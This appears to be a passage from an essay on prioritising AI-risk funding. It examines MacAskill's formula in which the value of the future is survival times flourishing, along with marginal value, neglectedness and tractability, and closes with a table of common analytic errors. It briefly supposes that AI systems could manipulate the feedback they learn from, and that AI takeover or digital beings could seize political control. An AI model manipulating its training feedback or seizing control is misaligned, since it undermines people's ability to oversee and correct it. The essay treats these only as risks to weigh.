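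Critics object that the agenda leaves out downside risk. Some neglected ideas could make AI systems more dangerous, for example by giving them a new way to manipulate the feedback they learn from. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of raising overall survival by 1 point and a 40% chance of lowering it by 1 point. Its expected gain is 0.2 points, a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. If the chances were reversed, the project would do harm on average, and neglectedness would make this worse because each extra dollar would have a larger effect. An idea may also be neglected because other researchers thought it was dangerous.

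### Survival times flourishing

The comparison that comes closest to the product formula is by William MacAskill, now at the research organisation Forethought. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, suggests that altruists concentrate too much on preventing catastrophe and too little on how good the future will be if we avoid one. He treats the value of the future as a product:

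value = S × F

S is the chance of survival. F, for flourishing, is the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve. For MacAskill, failing to survive includes both human extinction and a takeover by a valueless superintelligence that leaves people alive.

MacAskill illustrates the formula with a survival chance of 80% and flourishing of 10%, which makes the future worth 0.08. Raising the chance of survival to 100% would add 0.02, while raising flourishing to 100% would add 0.72. He therefore calls the lack of flourishing "36x greater in scale" than the risk of not surviving.

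The arithmetic is right, but both inputs are illustrative. For the first input, MacAskill mentions a Metaculus forecast of about 4% for extinction this century, a survey of superforecasters that gave 1%, and Ord's 16% for all existential catastrophes. The table shows how the ratio changes, with MacAskill's numbers in the first row and Ord's estimate in the second.

| Chance of survival | Flourishing | Gain from perfecting survival | Gain from perfecting flourishing | Ratio |
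|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 84% | 10% | 0.016 | 0.756 | 47 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The flourishing problem is larger than the survival problem whenever S is greater than F. MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. One of them is Greg Colbourn, a donor who took part in an online debate with MacAskill and put the risk of extinction from misaligned superintelligence at about 90% unless there is a global moratorium. If the chance of survival were 10%, the two problems would be the same size.

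Seth Herd, replying to MacAskill, argued that nobody who looks at alignment in detail can defend an estimate below 10% for the risk of disaster, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they study it. Another commenter answered that pessimists are more likely to enter the field. This disagreement matters less than it might seem, because the ratio is 9 even at 50% survival.

The estimate of flourishing matters just as much, and it depends on ethics as well as forecasting. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Forethought considers the view that value has an upper limit. If so, a happy, free and peaceful society of a hundred billion people might already be close to the best possible future. Flourishing could then be 90% instead of 10%, and survival would be the larger problem. Forethought finds this view intuitive but rejects it as a reason to focus only on existential risk, partly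 because we should be unsure which moral theory is right.

### Why the ratio of 36 is not marginal value

A ratio of 36 compares two complete solutions, which nobody can buy. A donor needs to know what the next dollar would change. For small changes, the formula becomes:

gain in value ≈ F × (gain in S) + S × (gain in F)

With MacAskill's numbers, a 1-point gain in survival is worth 0.001 and a 1-point gain in flourishing is worth 0.008, or 8 times as much. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from flourishing having 90 points left to gain, while survival has only 20. Those extra points are useful only if somebody can achieve them. A grant that raises survival by 0.01 points is as good as one that raises flourishing by 0.00125 points, however far survival and flourishing are from perfect.

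The full ratio could still serve as the importance factor in a three-factor score, provided tractability is the share of each problem that more resources would solve. But much of the gap between us and the best feasible future may be impossible to influence today. Counting that part makes the problem larger without making the next dollar more useful, so the tractability estimate has to fall to match.

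MacAskill treats survival and flourishing as complements because he multiplies them. Success in alignment therefore makes work on flourishing more valuable, and a better future makes alignment more valuable.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an exact formula for actions that affect both. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the value of the future if we do. The letter b marks what happens without the action, and x what happens with it:

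gain in value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The essay calls the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. In its example, the world's governments consider forming a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of the future by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. The plan does more harm than good, but someone who looked only at survival would approve of it. Counting an alignment grant's effect on loss of control but not its effect on power concentration is the same kind of mistake.

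The future after a narrow escape may also be worse than average. MacAskill notes that successful work on existential risk makes the most difference in worlds where the risk was high, and such worlds are more likely to be going badly in other ways, for example because of a war between great powers. If the worlds saved by extra safety work were worth only half as much as the average surviving world, a point of flourishing would be worth 16 times as much as a point of survival, rather than 8 times. This is the careful and careless futures problem again, except that it involves the quality of the future instead of the other routes.

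MacAskill's two categories also divide AI risks differently from the three routes. He lists AI-enabled coups under flourishing, along with AI systems' character, their legal rights and the governance of projects to build superintelligence. An analyst who treats a coup as a catastrophe in S must leave it out of F, or the estimate will count its harm twice. A funder who accepted MacAskill's argument would move money from alignment towards governance, so his use of neglectedness deserves close examination.

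### Whether flourishing is more neglected

MacAskill argues that flourishing is probably more neglected than survival because people care about it less. Hardly anyone wants to die or lose all their power, so a high risk of catastrophe would mean many people were failing badly at pursuing their own interests. A frightening but limited accident could prompt society to spend enormous sums on prevention. Few people feel as strongly about whether society will make a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now.

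He uses the US government's value of a statistical life, around $10 million, to show how much people care about survival. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1 percentage point risk of death is worth $10,000 to each person. For about 340 million people, that comes to $3.4 trillion, which is consistent with MacAskill's "over $1 trillion".

Some critics thought this figure proved little. Tremlett (2025) hosted a debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, on whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the future. During the debate, Christopher Clay observed that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, and suspected that they mainly want to avoid blame. Tremlett thought the figure made sense only for the small decisions that officials designed it for. MacAskill had already said that he didn't expect anyone to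 spend such amounts and was using them only to show how much untapped concern there might be.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that failures of rationality are normal whenever a problem requires foresight. For example, people spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing, which will kill most of them. MacAskill replied that people object much more strongly to dying within ten years. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that the risk could be high even if nobody is very irrational. If one company stops, another may continue, so each has a reason to carry on even though all would be safer if everyone stopped. A single overconfident company could also make the risk high.

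Shah and Mathers seem right that strong concern about survival might not lead to effective work. But even if MacAskill is right about the future, his argument is about money people have not yet spent. The formula should use the effort that will exist when the work matters. If governments will one day spend a trillion dollars on survival, some of today's safety grants will only bring forward work that would have happened anyway. Others could be unusually valuable because they give governments something useful to spend the money on.

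Another participant in the debate, Oscar D, pointed out that low interest in flourishing also affects tractability. More people will support work to prevent extinction, which makes that work more tractable. Work to change society's values will have fewer allies, so it will be more neglected but less tractable, and it isn't obvious which factor matters more.

MacAskill thinks the neglectedness of work on flourishing outweighs doubts about its tractability. He argues that tractability usually varies less than the other factors, and that we can't be confident an area is intractable when few people have tried it. He adds that work on flourishing has many parts, which are unlikely to all be hopeless. He is most persuaded by the history of work on AI takeover. A decade ago he doubted that anyone could do much about it, and there were almost no organisations to fund, but research and new organisations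 have since made the area tractable.

These arguments justify spending some money to find out what works, but not moving most of a budget. AI safety is one example of success, and people are less likely to remember neglected areas that stayed intractable. The claim that untested areas may be tractable also rests partly on their neglect, so an analyst who multiplies tractability by neglectedness risks counting the same lack of effort twice. MacAskill himself wrote in his introduction to the essays that if the argument fails, it will be because of tractability.

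The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised the most serious objection. He argued that extinction is permanent, whereas later generations could reverse an improvement in values or institutions. The benefits of work on flourishing may therefore fade unless something soon makes today's values or institutions permanent. MacAskill answered that such lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, because advanced AI could enforce institutions indefinitely or keep rulers alive. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely.

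Suppose 1,000 people work on survival and 40 on flourishing (the earlier headcounts for alignment and power concentration), returns are logarithmic, and MacAskill's 80% and 10% are correct. Suppose also that doubling the survival field would raise survival by 1 percentage point. By a rough calculation, which is not MacAskill's, an extra person would then be worth more on flourishing if doubling that field would raise flourishing by more than 0.005 percentage points. That threshold is low, and an ordinary error in either headcount wouldn't change the result. But work on flourishing could still fall short of it if later generations undo nearly everything. Returns also may not be logarithmic yet in a field of only 40 people.

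It can also be hard to tell which work would improve the future. One commenter argued that promoting flourishing is more reliably good than promoting survival, since survival might lead to a future with more suffering than happiness. Ben West replied that specific proposals for promoting flourishing are much less reliably good. For example, giving rights to digital beings might protect them from harm, but they could soon outnumber people and take political control. A donor unsure whether a proposal would help has the same problem as one considering AE Studio's riskier ideas.

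The grantmaker Tyler John added that a headcount leaves out opponents. He sees efforts to change the long-term future as something like power grabs by people with particular values, and expects powerful people to compete with them for resources. On his view, neglectedness favours changes that redistribute power only in the distant future, because few people today are fighting over that power. Only a few dozen people are trying to prevent AI-enabled coups, but anyone who hopes to gain from a coup has a reason to resist their work, so an analyst should lower the estimate of its tractability.

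MacAskill's comparison gives funders a good reason to explore work on flourishing, including ways to prevent coups. It doesn't show that flourishing should become their main focus, because the ratio of 36 doesn't measure how much of the problem anyone can solve.

### Recognising the errors in a text

Treating a problem's size as the marginal value of work on it, or ignoring a possible harm, can easily reverse a ranking. Leaving out the other routes usually has less effect on a choice between routes, unless one of them is very likely to end in catastrophe. The table lists signs to look for in a published comparison.

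| Error | How it shows in a text | Where it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Treating size as marginal value | The text estimates the benefit of solving the whole problem, then recommends where to give without estimating what a grant would change. | Reading MacAskill's 36 as a guide to the next dollar |
| Using the wrong headcount | The text gives the number of people working on all AI risks, and then compares individual routes. | Using the figure of 10,000 people for alignment |
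| Dividing problems inconsistently | The same event could belong to two problems on the list. | Bioweapons under both misuse and pandemics, or coups in both S and F |
| Counting neglect twice | The word "unexplored" appears as a reason for high tractability as well as high neglectedness. | Scores for research problems, or MacAskill's optimism about untested areas |
| Ignoring harm | The text describes who would benefit if the work succeeds, but not how it could make another risk worse. | AE Studio's riskier ideas |
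| Using neglect to settle an unclear sign | The text admits that the effect on other risks could be good or bad, then recommends the work because few people do it. | The power concentration profile |
| Leaving out other routes | The text says how many lives alignment would save without saying what else has to go well. | Comparing loss of control with a problem outside AI |
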